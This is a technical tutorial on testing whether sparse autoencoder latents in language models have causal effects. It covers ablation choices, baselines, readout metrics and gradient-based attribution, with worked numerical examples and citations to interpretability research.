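# Testing whether sparse autoencoder latents are causally used by the model

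## What a latent is, and why a clear label does not show that the model uses it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which people can rarely interpret individually. The autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few vectors from a much larger set that it learned in training. Each vector belongs to a unit called a latent, and the latents and their vectors make up the autoencoder's dictionary. Many latents are active only on text that a person can describe in a few words, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or passages in Arabic script, and that description becomes the latent's label.

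Researchers use labelled latents to explain what a model does and to change it. Both uses require the model's later computation to depend on the latent, but a label only describes when the latent is active. Testing for that dependence requires changing the latent while holding everything else fixed, then measuring the output. Many papers call latents "features", but it is safer to keep that word for what the model itself represents, because experiments have yet to establish whether a given latent matches anything the model represents.

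### From tokens to scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its result to what it received, so x becomes x + f(x). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What an early layer adds to the stream stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In the largest GPT-2 model, the vector at each position has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

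In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but later ones gave plausible guesses, which were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. The logit lens works on any vector of the right length, including the one a latent contributes, and lists the tokens that vector would promote if nothing downstream altered it.

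The condition matters because the lens can miss information that the model carries. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeats the word "plasma" from earlier in a sentence. The model must have carried the word in some form through its earlier layers, but the lens shows it only in the very last ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently.

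### The autoencoder's equations

Write x for one activation vector. The encoder computes the latents' activations z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is one latent's encoder direction. The latent's activation depends on how far x points along that direction, plus a bias. The function f then sets most of the entries of z to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes every negative value, while other designs learn a threshold or keep only the largest entries. The decoder builds an approximation of x from what remains:

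x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Column j of W_dec is the decoder direction d_j of latent j, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus the sum of z_j d_j over the active latents. The encoder direction determines what the latent detects in the activation x, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The error term x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

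*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activation of the latents, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error term.

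This objective does not depend on what the model does next. Reconstructing a part of x that later layers ignore improves it as much as reconstructing an equally large part that the answer depends on. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) noted that what the autoencoder learns "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone". They also saw an advantage in this. Because training never uses downstream effects, a sensible downstream effect is new evidence for a latent.

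### Where the labels come from

To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent is most active. A person or another language model then describes what those passages have in common. It is good practice to also sample passages with weaker activations, where the pattern is usually less clear. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds at full strength almost only to the bridge, and weakly to other bridges and tourist sights.

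A label can rest on fairly precise measurement. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data of Bricken and colleagues' model, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent is active, and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. The latent misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent. For concepts with no simple definition, Templeton and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had Claude 3 Opus grade how well a description fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), on roughly 1,000 activations of each latent. They chose the four latents in that test for their clarity. The paper's examples came from public text collections that contain none of the dialogues used to fine-tune the model, so a label based on them could miss what a latent does in conversation.

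All of this is evidence about activation. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability methods by the kind of causal claim they can support, and they put automated labelling at the lowest level, association. A high score is evidence that the description predicts when the latent will be active on new text, but it does not confirm that the latent has any causal role. It may not even show that the dictionary found something that belongs to the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with the encoder or decoder directions frozen at random values, or with the decoder directions held close to random starting points. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. Part of each restricted dictionary could still learn, so the result does not show that labels are worthless, but it does show that a dictionary can get a good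 label score without being fully trained.

### A latent that tracks a concept and does nothing

A latent can have a clear label even if the model does not use it. For example, suppose an activation has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which both equal 1 on French text and 0 on all other text. The rest of the model ignores x₁ and computes a single logit, 4x₂, for the token "oui". Suppose also that a dictionary has two latents and no biases. Latent A reads and writes the direction (1, 0), and latent B reads and writes the direction (0, 1).

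Both latents are active only on French text. The label "French" is accurate for both and would get a perfect score, and both latents correlate perfectly with the logit. The reconstruction has no error. On a French sentence, setting A to zero changes the activation from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves the logit at 4. Setting B to zero changes the activation to (1, 0) and lowers the logit to 0.

More text would not help to tell A from B. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, every observation fits the rules 4x₁ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ as well as it fits the true rule. Only an intervention produces the activation (0, 1). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that activation data alone do not always determine an intervention's effect.

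The example is slightly unrealistic because, with perfectly matched coordinates, the training objective would favour one merged latent along (1, 1). That latent reconstructs the same activation with a total latent activation of about 1.41, compared with 2 for A and B together. Ablating the merged latent would remove the logit, even though the model uses only one of the two coordinates the latent writes to. Separate latents are more plausible when the coordinates nearly always match but sometimes differ.

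Trained networks contain directions like x₁. The hidden activations of an MLP affect the rest of the model only through multiplication by an output matrix, and since the hidden layer is usually wider than the residual stream, that matrix maps many directions to zero. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call a direction "causally disconnected" if it distinguishes two prompts but is mapped to zero in this way, so that it cannot affect anything downstream. They found such components in directions that an optimiser had selected as important in real language tasks. Those directions were not latents, so the work doesn't estimate how many latents are unused, but it shows that a direction in an MLP's hidden layer can be a good detector without affecting any later layer. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

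Guo and colleagues describe a case in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical ranking based on activations put one latent first among 39 candidates for the task, but removing it barely changed the probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after the fact to illustrate the problem, so it is little evidence of how often the problem occurs. Templeton and colleagues compared the active latents on two prompts more systematically and found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a latent was and how much removing it mattered.

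### Four claims and the experiments that bear on them

The statement that a model "has a latent for" some concept can mean several things:

- Detection: the latent is active when the concept is present, and otherwise silent.
- Necessity: if the latent's contribution goes, so does the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: setting the latent produces the behaviour where it would not have occurred.
- Uniformity: changing the latent has the same effect in every context.

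A latent can be necessary for an output, sufficient for it, or consistent in the direction of its effect without having the other two properties. Suppose two latents, each either 0 or 1, feed an output that equals the larger of the two. Switching on either is sufficient to make the output 1, but when both are on, neither is necessary. If the output is instead their product, each is necessary and neither is sufficient alone. And if some other part of the context can flip the sign of a latent's contribution, the latent may affect the output on every input without consistently raising or lowering it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) treats the consistency of a latent's effect separately from whether the latent matters at all. In the dictionaries tested, few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction, which justifies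 the separation.

Detection needs only observation. The other claims need an intervention, and the common ones are variants of a single edit. Replace latent j's activation z_j with a chosen value c, keep the other latents and the error term as they were, and the activation becomes

x′ = x + (c − z_j) d_j

Ablation sets c to zero, or to a reference value such as the latent's average activation, and tests necessity. Clamping holds c at a chosen value, possibly negative or far above the normal range, and tests sufficiency when the concept is absent from the input. Patching replaces c with its value from a run on another input, and can test either claim. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether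 the original value is necessary to maintain it. For example, one could store a latent's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Steering adds a fixed multiple of d_j regardless of the latent's activation, and also tests sufficiency.

Establishing that an effect is uniform requires repeating the same intervention in many contexts and examining the spread of results. The formula also shows that all of these edits move the activation only along the decoder direction. The encoder can affect only the size of the edit, and in steering it is not used at all. A latent's label, however, comes from what its encoder responds to.

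The first large dictionary studies already paired labels with interventions. Bricken and colleagues converted the decoder direction of their Arabic-script latent into token scores, much as the logit lens does, and found that it favoured Arabic characters. They noted that this might exaggerate the latent's role. For instance, the scores could be too small to matter at the latent's usual activations, or the latent might be active only where other influences had already made those tokens very unlikely. So they also intervened on the latent. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and clamping it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers changed the samples in line with the label.

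Templeton and colleagues tried to show two things about each latent they examined closely: that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, and that intervening on the latent has a relevant effect on behaviour. One latent was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on errors such as division by zero. They noted that this showed only that the latent responds to bugs, and then clamped it. When they clamped it to three times its maximum activation, the model generated an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, the model responded to faulty code with the output that working code would have produced. The positive clamp is good evidence of sufficiency on that prompt. The negative clamp is weaker evidence of necessity than it looks, because it subtracts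 far more than the latent ever adds, whereas an ablation would only set the latent to zero.

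## How to ablate one latent and measure the effect

The size of the effect measured when ablating a latent depends on choices that researchers often leave unstated. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which concerns ablation in a vision model, lists three: the replacement value, the metric, and the reference distribution, meaning the inputs that supply replacement values. Ablating a latent also requires choosing which token positions to edit and how to treat the error term. It helps to decide first what claim the experiment will test, since most of the other choices follow from it.

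### The claim and the inputs

A testable claim about a latent specifies the latent and its layer, the kind of input, the readout (the output quantity the experimenter measures) and the direction of the expected change. For example, "the model uses its French latent" is too vague to test, but an experiment can test whether removing that latent's contribution at layer 12 lowers the log-probability of the correct French word on prompts that ask for a French translation.

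Researchers should test a latent on different prompts from the ones they used to select it, because some latents look important in any one sample by chance. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects.

The latent has to be active on the test inputs. Where z_j is already zero, zero ablation changes nothing, so the lack of an effect is no evidence about the latent. Including many such inputs also dilutes the average effect. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand and removing it raises the model's loss by 2 at those tokens, the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.002. Testing only the passages with the strongest activations overstates the latent's typical effect, because the edit grows with the activation. It is better to sample from the latent's whole active range.

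Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested latents tied to a single word. They searched 4,096 sequences of web text, each 128 tokens long, for positions where each latent was active, and excluded latents with fewer than five such positions. For their copying, rule-following and translation tasks, Hoang and colleagues kept only prompts that the unmodified model answered correctly. This makes sense because a test of necessity needs a behaviour that ablation could remove, but it limits the result to prompts the model can already handle.

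### Token positions

A latent has a separate activation at every token position. In models such as GPT-2 and Gemma, attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so an edit can change predictions only at its own position and later ones. The model's answer comes from the last position of the prompt, but editing only there can miss effects of the latent's activations at earlier positions.

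Ablating a latent only at the final position can miss many effects. Guo and colleagues estimated the effect of ablating selected latents on a range of tasks. The estimate was not negligible for 548 combinations of latent and task, and in 213 of these the latent never fired at the final position. For example, in the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a latent could fire on "Turkey" and affect the answer because attention later moves information from that position. Guo and colleagues therefore ablated each latent at every position except the first.

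Ablating the latent at all positions tests whether the model's output depends on it anywhere in the prompt. If it does, ablating it at one position at a time can show where, although the separate effects need not add up to the effect of ablating all positions at once.

### The replacement value

Ablating a latent usually means replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its activation on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or has to process a combination of activations that never occurred in training. To test whether the model needs the latent, we want to measure only the effect of deletion, so any damage from spoofing makes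 the latent look more necessary than it is.

They estimated how large this problem is for attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2-small, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For each component they searched for the constant value that did the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. Replacing a component's output with a constant removes all its information about the particular input, so if another input-independent replacement does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 33% of the damage of mean ablation and 18% of the damage of values drawn from random other inputs, so most of the damage measured by these usual methods on this task came from spoofing.

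These figures should not be applied directly to latents. Zero has no special meaning for an attention head's output, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary for that reason. But a latent in a sparse dictionary is at zero on most tokens, so zero is its normal value when its concept is absent. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, which for a sparse latent would usually be zero. Setting a latent to zero can still spoof the model. If the "French" latent is set to zero in the middle of a French sentence, other latents and the error term still carry signs of French, and that combination may never have occurred in training.

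Mean ablation assumes that the average is a neutral value, which is doubtful for a latent that is usually off. If a latent is at 3 on a third of inputs and at 0 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Applying the mean at every position also switches the latent on wherever it was off. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) used a separate mean for each token position when evaluating sets of latents. This is reasonable when the prompts share a template, but in ordinary text a given position has no fixed role.

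The mean also depends on the inputs used to compute it. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean ablation and replacement from another input delete only information that varies across the chosen distribution. Suppose every prompt is French and the latent is always at 3. The mean is then also 3, so mean ablation changes nothing, however much the model relies on the latent. This can be useful when the aim is to remove only what distinguishes one prompt from another, but a researcher who overlooks it could easily conclude that the model doesn't use an important latent.

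Resample ablation replaces a latent's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this as probably the most principled option, because every replacement is a value that actually occurs. If the latent is rarely active, though, nearly every replacement is zero, so the result will be close to that of zero ablation. Choosing the other input deliberately gives a narrower test. For example, if "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ only in grammatical number, replacing the latent's value on the first with its value on the second tests only what the latent contributes to that difference.

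Zero is the natural default replacement value for a single sparse latent. The experiment is worth repeating with the latent's mean over a stated set of inputs, much as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments on larger components. If the two results disagree, the conclusion depends on the replacement value, and the write-up should include this caveat.

### The baseline

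An ablation effect is the difference between two runs of the model, which should differ only in the latent. There are two sound ways to do this.

One way to ablate latent j is to keep the autoencoder's error term. The first run uses the original activation x, and the second uses x − z_j d_j, where z_j is the latent's activation and d_j is its decoder vector. Cho et al. and Guo et al. both do this. Some published dictionaries operate on rescaled activations, so experimenters using them have to convert the edit back to the model's scale.

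The other option is to use the reconstruction in both runs, replacing x with x̂ in the first and with x̂ − z_j d_j in the second. Hoang and colleagues chose this one.

It is a mistake to compare a run on x̂ − z_j d_j with a run on x. Those activations differ by the whole error term as well as the latent's contribution, so the measured effect of the latent also includes that of everything the dictionary left out.

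To see the difference, suppose two latents are active on an input, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and activations 3 and 1. The decoder has no bias, and the error term is (0.1, 0.2). The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8), and adding the error term gives the original activation, (3.7, 1.0). The readout is a single logit equal to twice the first coordinate plus the second, so the original logit is 2 × 3.7 + 1.0 = 8.4.

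Ablating latent 1 while keeping the error term leaves the activation vector at (0.7, 1.0) and the logit at 2.4, an effect of −6.0. With the reconstruction in both runs, the logit falls from 8.0 to 2.0, which is also an effect of −6.0. The mistaken comparison, between the ablated reconstruction's 2.0 and the original 8.4, gives −6.4 because it includes the 0.4 that the error term adds to the logit (2 × 0.1 + 0.2). Setting latent 1 to a mean activation of 1 while keeping the error term gives a vector of (1.7, 1.0), a logit of 4.4 and an effect of −4.0.

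The error would be 0.4 even for a latent that did nothing, though it is small next to 6.0. In real models the error term can matter far more than any single latent. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the models' performance on subject-verb agreement. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that removing them in a subject-verb agreement circuit in Gemma-2-2B destroyed performance completely, although restoring a narrow group of latents in the middle-to-late layers brought it back. The mistaken comparison would include this kind of damage in the result for every latent. A quick check is to "ablate" a latent that is inactive on the input. Correct code gives an effect of zero, but the mistaken comparison in the example gives −0.4.

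The two sound baselines measure slightly different things. Keeping the error term measures how much the model depends on the latent when it runs normally, but the effect may be small because the error term contains some of the same information. Using the reconstruction in both runs rules out that possibility, but the model is then already degraded before the ablation. For a claim about the original model, keeping the error term is the better default.

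### The readout

The simplest readout is the target logit, the score of the token the claim is about. It changes roughly in proportion to what reaches the end of the residual stream, so it registers partial effects. But if an ablation lowers every logit by 1, the target logit falls even though no probability changes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) corrects for this by recording the change in every token's logit and subtracting the median change. The changes across all tokens also show how widely an effect spreads. On a measure that would reach 100% if all logits changed equally, ablating a latent scored 10–14%, while ablating a single residual stream coordinate scored about 60%.

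The choice of target token also matters. Cho and colleagues measured the logit of the word each latent stands for, at positions where the latent was active. But the logits at those positions are scores for the next token. A latent for "San" might matter mainly because it raises the logit of "Francisco", and measuring the logit of "San" would miss this effect.

A logit difference compares the target's logit with that of a chosen rival. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of one verb form from that of the other, which is the same as subtracting their logits. Any shift common to both forms cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between singular and plural but cannot detect a latent that makes a verb more likely without favoring either form. A smaller difference can also mean that the rival rose rather than that the target fell, and checking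 each logit separately shows which happened. General damage to the model also tends to shrink the difference. Distinguishing this damage from a specific effect requires a matched control, which is a comparable latent that receives the same edit.

The target token's probability and log-probability depend on the logits of all competing tokens, but how much an ablation changes them also depends heavily on the target's probability before the ablation. Suppose an ablation lowers the target logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. A probability of 0.50 drops to 0.12, a fall of about 1.43 in log-probability, while a probability of 0.999 drops only to 0.993, a fall of about 0.006. When the model is very confident in the target, a substantial contribution can therefore look negligible on both measures.

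Loss is the negative log-probability of the token that comes next in the text, usually averaged over many tokens. It doesn't require choosing a target token, so it suits broad claims such as "the model predicts Arabic worse without this latent". However, averaging can hide the effect of a latent that helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Loss also stays the same if the ablation only shifts probability among the incorrect tokens.

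The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's entire output distribution before and after the edit. If p is the original distribution and q the one after ablation, it equals the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so improvements and losses cannot cancel. However, it doesn't show whether the model's predictions got better or worse, or which tokens changed. A large value might reflect probability moving between two synonyms, which is irrelevant to most claims.

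Accuracy changes only when an edit changes which token has the highest logit. In the example above, ablating latent 1 would cut the correct token's logit from 8.4 to 2.4. If the highest-scoring incorrect token had a logit of 2, accuracy would not change, but if it had a logit of 3, the model's answer would become wrong. Accuracy is appropriate when the claim is about task success, but it is a poor way to discover which latents contribute.

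*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends computing several metrics, since they take little compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics conflict. For a single latent, a reasonable minimum is one metric that tests the specific claim, such as a logit difference, and one that covers the whole output, such as KL divergence, to help show whether the ablation changed much else.

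### Later layers and the route to the output

In the example, the logit was a linear function of the activation, so we could compute the effect of −6.0 from the latent's activation and decoder direction alone. Most latents have attention and MLP blocks after them, which respond nonlinearly. Even at the last layer, the model rescales the vector before computing logits.

Suppose the example has one later neuron, which computes max(0, x₁ − 2) from the first coordinate and subtracts the result from the logit. On the original activation, the neuron outputs 1.7, so the logit is 6.7 instead of 8.4. Ablating latent 1 reduces the neuron's output to 0.

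| Comparison for latent 1 | Linear readout | With the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero, error term kept | −6.0 | −4.3 |
| Set to zero, reconstruction in both runs | −6.0 | −4.4 |
| Ablated reconstruction against original (mistaken) | −6.4 | −4.7 |
| Set to the mean of 1, error term kept | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| Resampled (0 on two thirds of draws, 3 on one third), error term kept | −4.0 | −2.9 |

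The two sound baselines now differ slightly, because the neuron's response depends on whether the error term is present. No single correction would therefore fix the mistaken comparison, whose result is off by 0.4 from one sound baseline and by 0.3 from the other. Mean and resample ablation agreed when the readout was linear, but now they differ. As *The Hydra Effect* notes, mean ablation gives the effect of an average activation, while resample ablation gives the average of many effects. The effects of ablating each latent separately also don't sum to the effect of ablating both. With the error term kept, ablating latent 2 alone gives −1.4, and the two separate effects sum to −5.7, but ablating both latents together gives −6.3.

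The latent in the example also affects the output by two routes. The direct effect is the latent's contribution along the residual stream straight to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by 6.0. There is also a mediated effect, which passes through a later component. Ablating the latent switches off a neuron that was lowering the logit, which raises the logit by 1.7. An ordinary ablation measures only the total, −4.3.

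Path patching can separate the ablation's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later blocks. A researcher first runs the model normally and stores the output of every later attention and MLP block. A second run includes the ablation but replaces each of those blocks' outputs with the stored one, so the edit reaches the logits only through the residual stream. This run gives the direct effect, and subtracting it from the total effect gives the effect through later blocks.

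A variant measures the effect that passes through one suspected intermediary. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes an example that involves ablating a group of attention heads in the first layer, saving the output of one head in the second layer, and then inserting that output into a normal run. Any change in the final result must come through that second-layer head. For a latent, the first step would be to ablate it instead of the heads. This variant is useful because, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ordinary patching can fail to distinguish a component that acts only through a second one from a component that acts directly while the second amplifies or partly cancels its effect.

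Cho and colleagues' results suggest that how an ablation affects the output depends on the latent's layer. In Gemma-2-2B, using Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, ablating a single-word latent lowered the target logit by an average of 0.262 in the last quarter of the layers, but only 0.020 in the first quarter. They also applied the logit lens at each later layer to measure how much an ablation disturbed the predictions there. Across the models they compared, early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as late ones, probably in part because early layers have more layers after them. For a latent near the start of the model, the final logit may reflect very little of what the ablation changed, so it makes sense to record the changes at intermediate layers as well.

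## Estimating the effects of many latents with gradients

Ablating a latent takes an extra run of the model on every prompt. Testing k components on n prompts therefore takes on the order of nk runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. Inactive latents need no run, but if 100 latents are active at each position of a 200-token prompt, measuring each one at each position still takes 20,000 runs for one layer and one prompt. Gradients approximate the effects of all these ablations at once.

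### From gradient to attribution

Let F be the readout, such as a logit, and x the activation that we want to edit. The gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast F changes as each coordinate of x changes. Standard software computes it by working backwards through the network from the output, and one such backward pass gives the gradient at every layer and token position. For a small edit Δ, the effect on the readout is roughly the edit times the gradient:

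F(x + Δ) − F(x) ≈ Δ · ∇F(x)

Replacing latent j's activation z_j with a value c makes the edit (c − z_j) d_j, where d_j is the latent's decoder direction. The estimated effect is then

(c − z_j) (d_j · ∇F(x))

and for zero ablation it is −z_j (d_j · ∇F(x)). If the edit covers several token positions, we add up the estimates for each. This number is the latent's attribution for that intervention. After the backward pass, each further latent costs only one dot product. When c comes from another prompt, researchers call the method attribution patching, and it needs a second forward pass to collect the replacement values. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used it to estimate the importance of many connections in a model with two forward passes and one backward pass.

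The earlier worked example shows when the estimate is exact. The activation there is (3.7, 1.0), and latent 1 contributes 3 × (1, 0). The logit is 2x₁ + x₂, minus the output of a later neuron, max(0, x₁ − 2). Without the neuron, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so the attribution for ablating latent 1 is −3 × 2 = −6, which is the true effect. With the neuron, a small rise in x₁ adds 2 per unit directly and subtracts 1 through the neuron, so the gradient is (1, 1) and the attribution is −3. The true effect is −4.3. The estimate is wrong because the neuron switches off once x₁ falls below 2, and the gradient at the starting point does not reflect this. Ablating latent 2 leaves the neuron on, so its attribution of −1.4 is exact.

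### Correcting for curvature

Integrated gradients takes more computation because it averages the gradient over several points between the start and the end of the edit. In the example, ablating latent 1 moves x₁ from 3.7 to 0.7. The slope is 1 for the first 1.7 units and 2 for the remaining 1.3, which gives a total of 1.7 + 2.6 = 4.3, the true size of the effect. In practice, researchers sample a limited number of points, and with ten evenly spaced ones, as Marks and colleagues used, the estimate is −4.5. Latents that do not depend on one another can share the computation, but latents in successive layers cannot, so the extra computation grows with both the number of points and the depth of the model.

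A correction that uses only the starting point takes less computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of attribution patching into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder. Computing the quadratic term takes one additional calculation, which measures how the gradient changes along the edit. This should work well where the model responds smoothly, but it would not help with the neuron in the example, whose slope is constant until it suddenly changes.

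Attention can cause much larger errors. Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.999 on one token, and ablating a latent would lower that token's score by 6.9. The weight would fall to about 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.007 because the softmax that turns scores into weights is saturated, meaning almost flat, near 1. The same problem arises near zero, where a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Integrated gradients can catch such effects because it takes some of its gradients on the steep part of the curve.

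Researchers had also suspected that layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activations before each block, causes errors in attribution patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by comparing GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation. Attribution patching was no more accurate on the modified model, so most of the error probably comes from other nonlinear parts of the model.

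Marks and colleagues provide the best direct check on accuracy for latents, comparing estimated and exact effects on 30 inputs. Simple attribution was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much better. The estimates may not be as accurate in other models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in models that control robots. In one model, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In another, attribution patching predicted that one type of change to the instruction would have the largest positive effect, but exact patching gave a negative effect.

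### Ranking latents and the links between them

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find the latents that contribute to a behaviour and how those latents affect one another. They studied Pythia-70M, a small open model, and Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders for the attention blocks, the MLPs and the residual stream. For subject-verb agreement, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and measured how strongly the model preferred one verb form over the other.

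They treated each latent and error term at each token position as a separate node. A node's score is the estimated effect of replacing its value on one prompt with its value on the other, averaged over the prompt pairs. They estimated these effects with integrated gradients and kept the nodes whose scores exceeded a threshold in absolute value. On text without a shared template, they instead estimated the effect of setting values to zero, and summed each latent's effects over positions before averaging. Positive and negative effects cancel in the average, so a latent that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half scores zero.

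A link from an earlier latent u to a later latent v gets its own score, which is the product of the change in u between the two prompts, the rate at which v responds to u, and the rate at which the readout responds to v. If u falls by 2, v rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and the readout rises by 3 for each unit of v, the link scores −2 × 0.5 × 3 = −3. The rate from u to v counts only direct influence, because the calculation holds all the nodes between them constant. The encoder gives a latent that is off a gradient of zero, so a link score based on that gradient misses any later latent that the edit would have switched on.

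It is also easy to make every latent's gradient zero by mistake. This happens if the code computes the error term as x − x̂ and lets gradients flow through it, because a change in a latent then changes the reconstruction and the error term by equal and opposite amounts. Marks and colleagues avoided this by treating the error term as a constant when they computed the latents' gradients. Taking the gradient with respect to x and multiplying it by d_j, as in the formula above, also works.

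They then checked the rankings with actual ablations on prompt pairs they had not used for the ranking. They set every node outside the selected group to its average and measured how much of the original preference for the correct verb remained. About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B were enough to preserve most of it. Preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison favours the dictionaries somewhat, since each error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. They also left out the first third of the network, where nodes often respond to particular words that did not recur in the test prompts. In the opposite test, ablating only a few of the selected nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error terms in place. This is good evidence that the ranking finds groups of latents that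 matter, and the team later used the same scores to help choose latents to remove from a classifier.

### Why activation data cannot replace the gradient

Attribution requires access to the model's gradients. Many researchers instead choose latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour, using correlations, differences between group averages or linear probes. As noted earlier, Guo and colleagues proved that such data do not in general determine the effect of an intervention.

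In the French example from the first section, x₁ and x₂ were always equal, so the rule 4x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂) fits the observations equally well for every value of t. Under that rule, ablating latent A changes the logit by −t, which could be any number.

The same argument applies whenever an edit moves the activation in a direction that the observed inputs do not cover, unless we can rule out some of the possible response functions in advance. To measure how often this happened in their own experiment, Guo and colleagues grouped prompts with the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations varied in at most ten independent directions. The median steering edit had more than 99.9% of its length outside those directions. Larger collections of text would cover more directions, so this figure applies to their experimental design rather than to activation data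 in general.

### Three reasons a probe gets the effect wrong

A linear probe can still predict the effect of an edit. It fits a line relating the model's output to how far the activation extends along a latent's decoder direction, and the predicted effect is the slope times the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues proved that the gap between this prediction and the attribution equals the sum of two terms minus a third.

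The Stein residual arises because the slope of a line fitted across prompts can differ from the model's average local slope. For example, if the output is x³ and the inputs are −1 and 1, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3.

The omitted-variable term covers everything that varies with the latent but that the intervention doesn't change. In the original French example, the logit rises by 4 whenever x₁ goes from 0 to 1, so a probe on x₁ predicts an effect of 4 per unit, but the true effect of changing x₁ alone is zero. Token positions cause the same problem. A probe that reads only the final position predicts no effect from ablating a latent that is never active there, even if the answer depends heavily on that latent.

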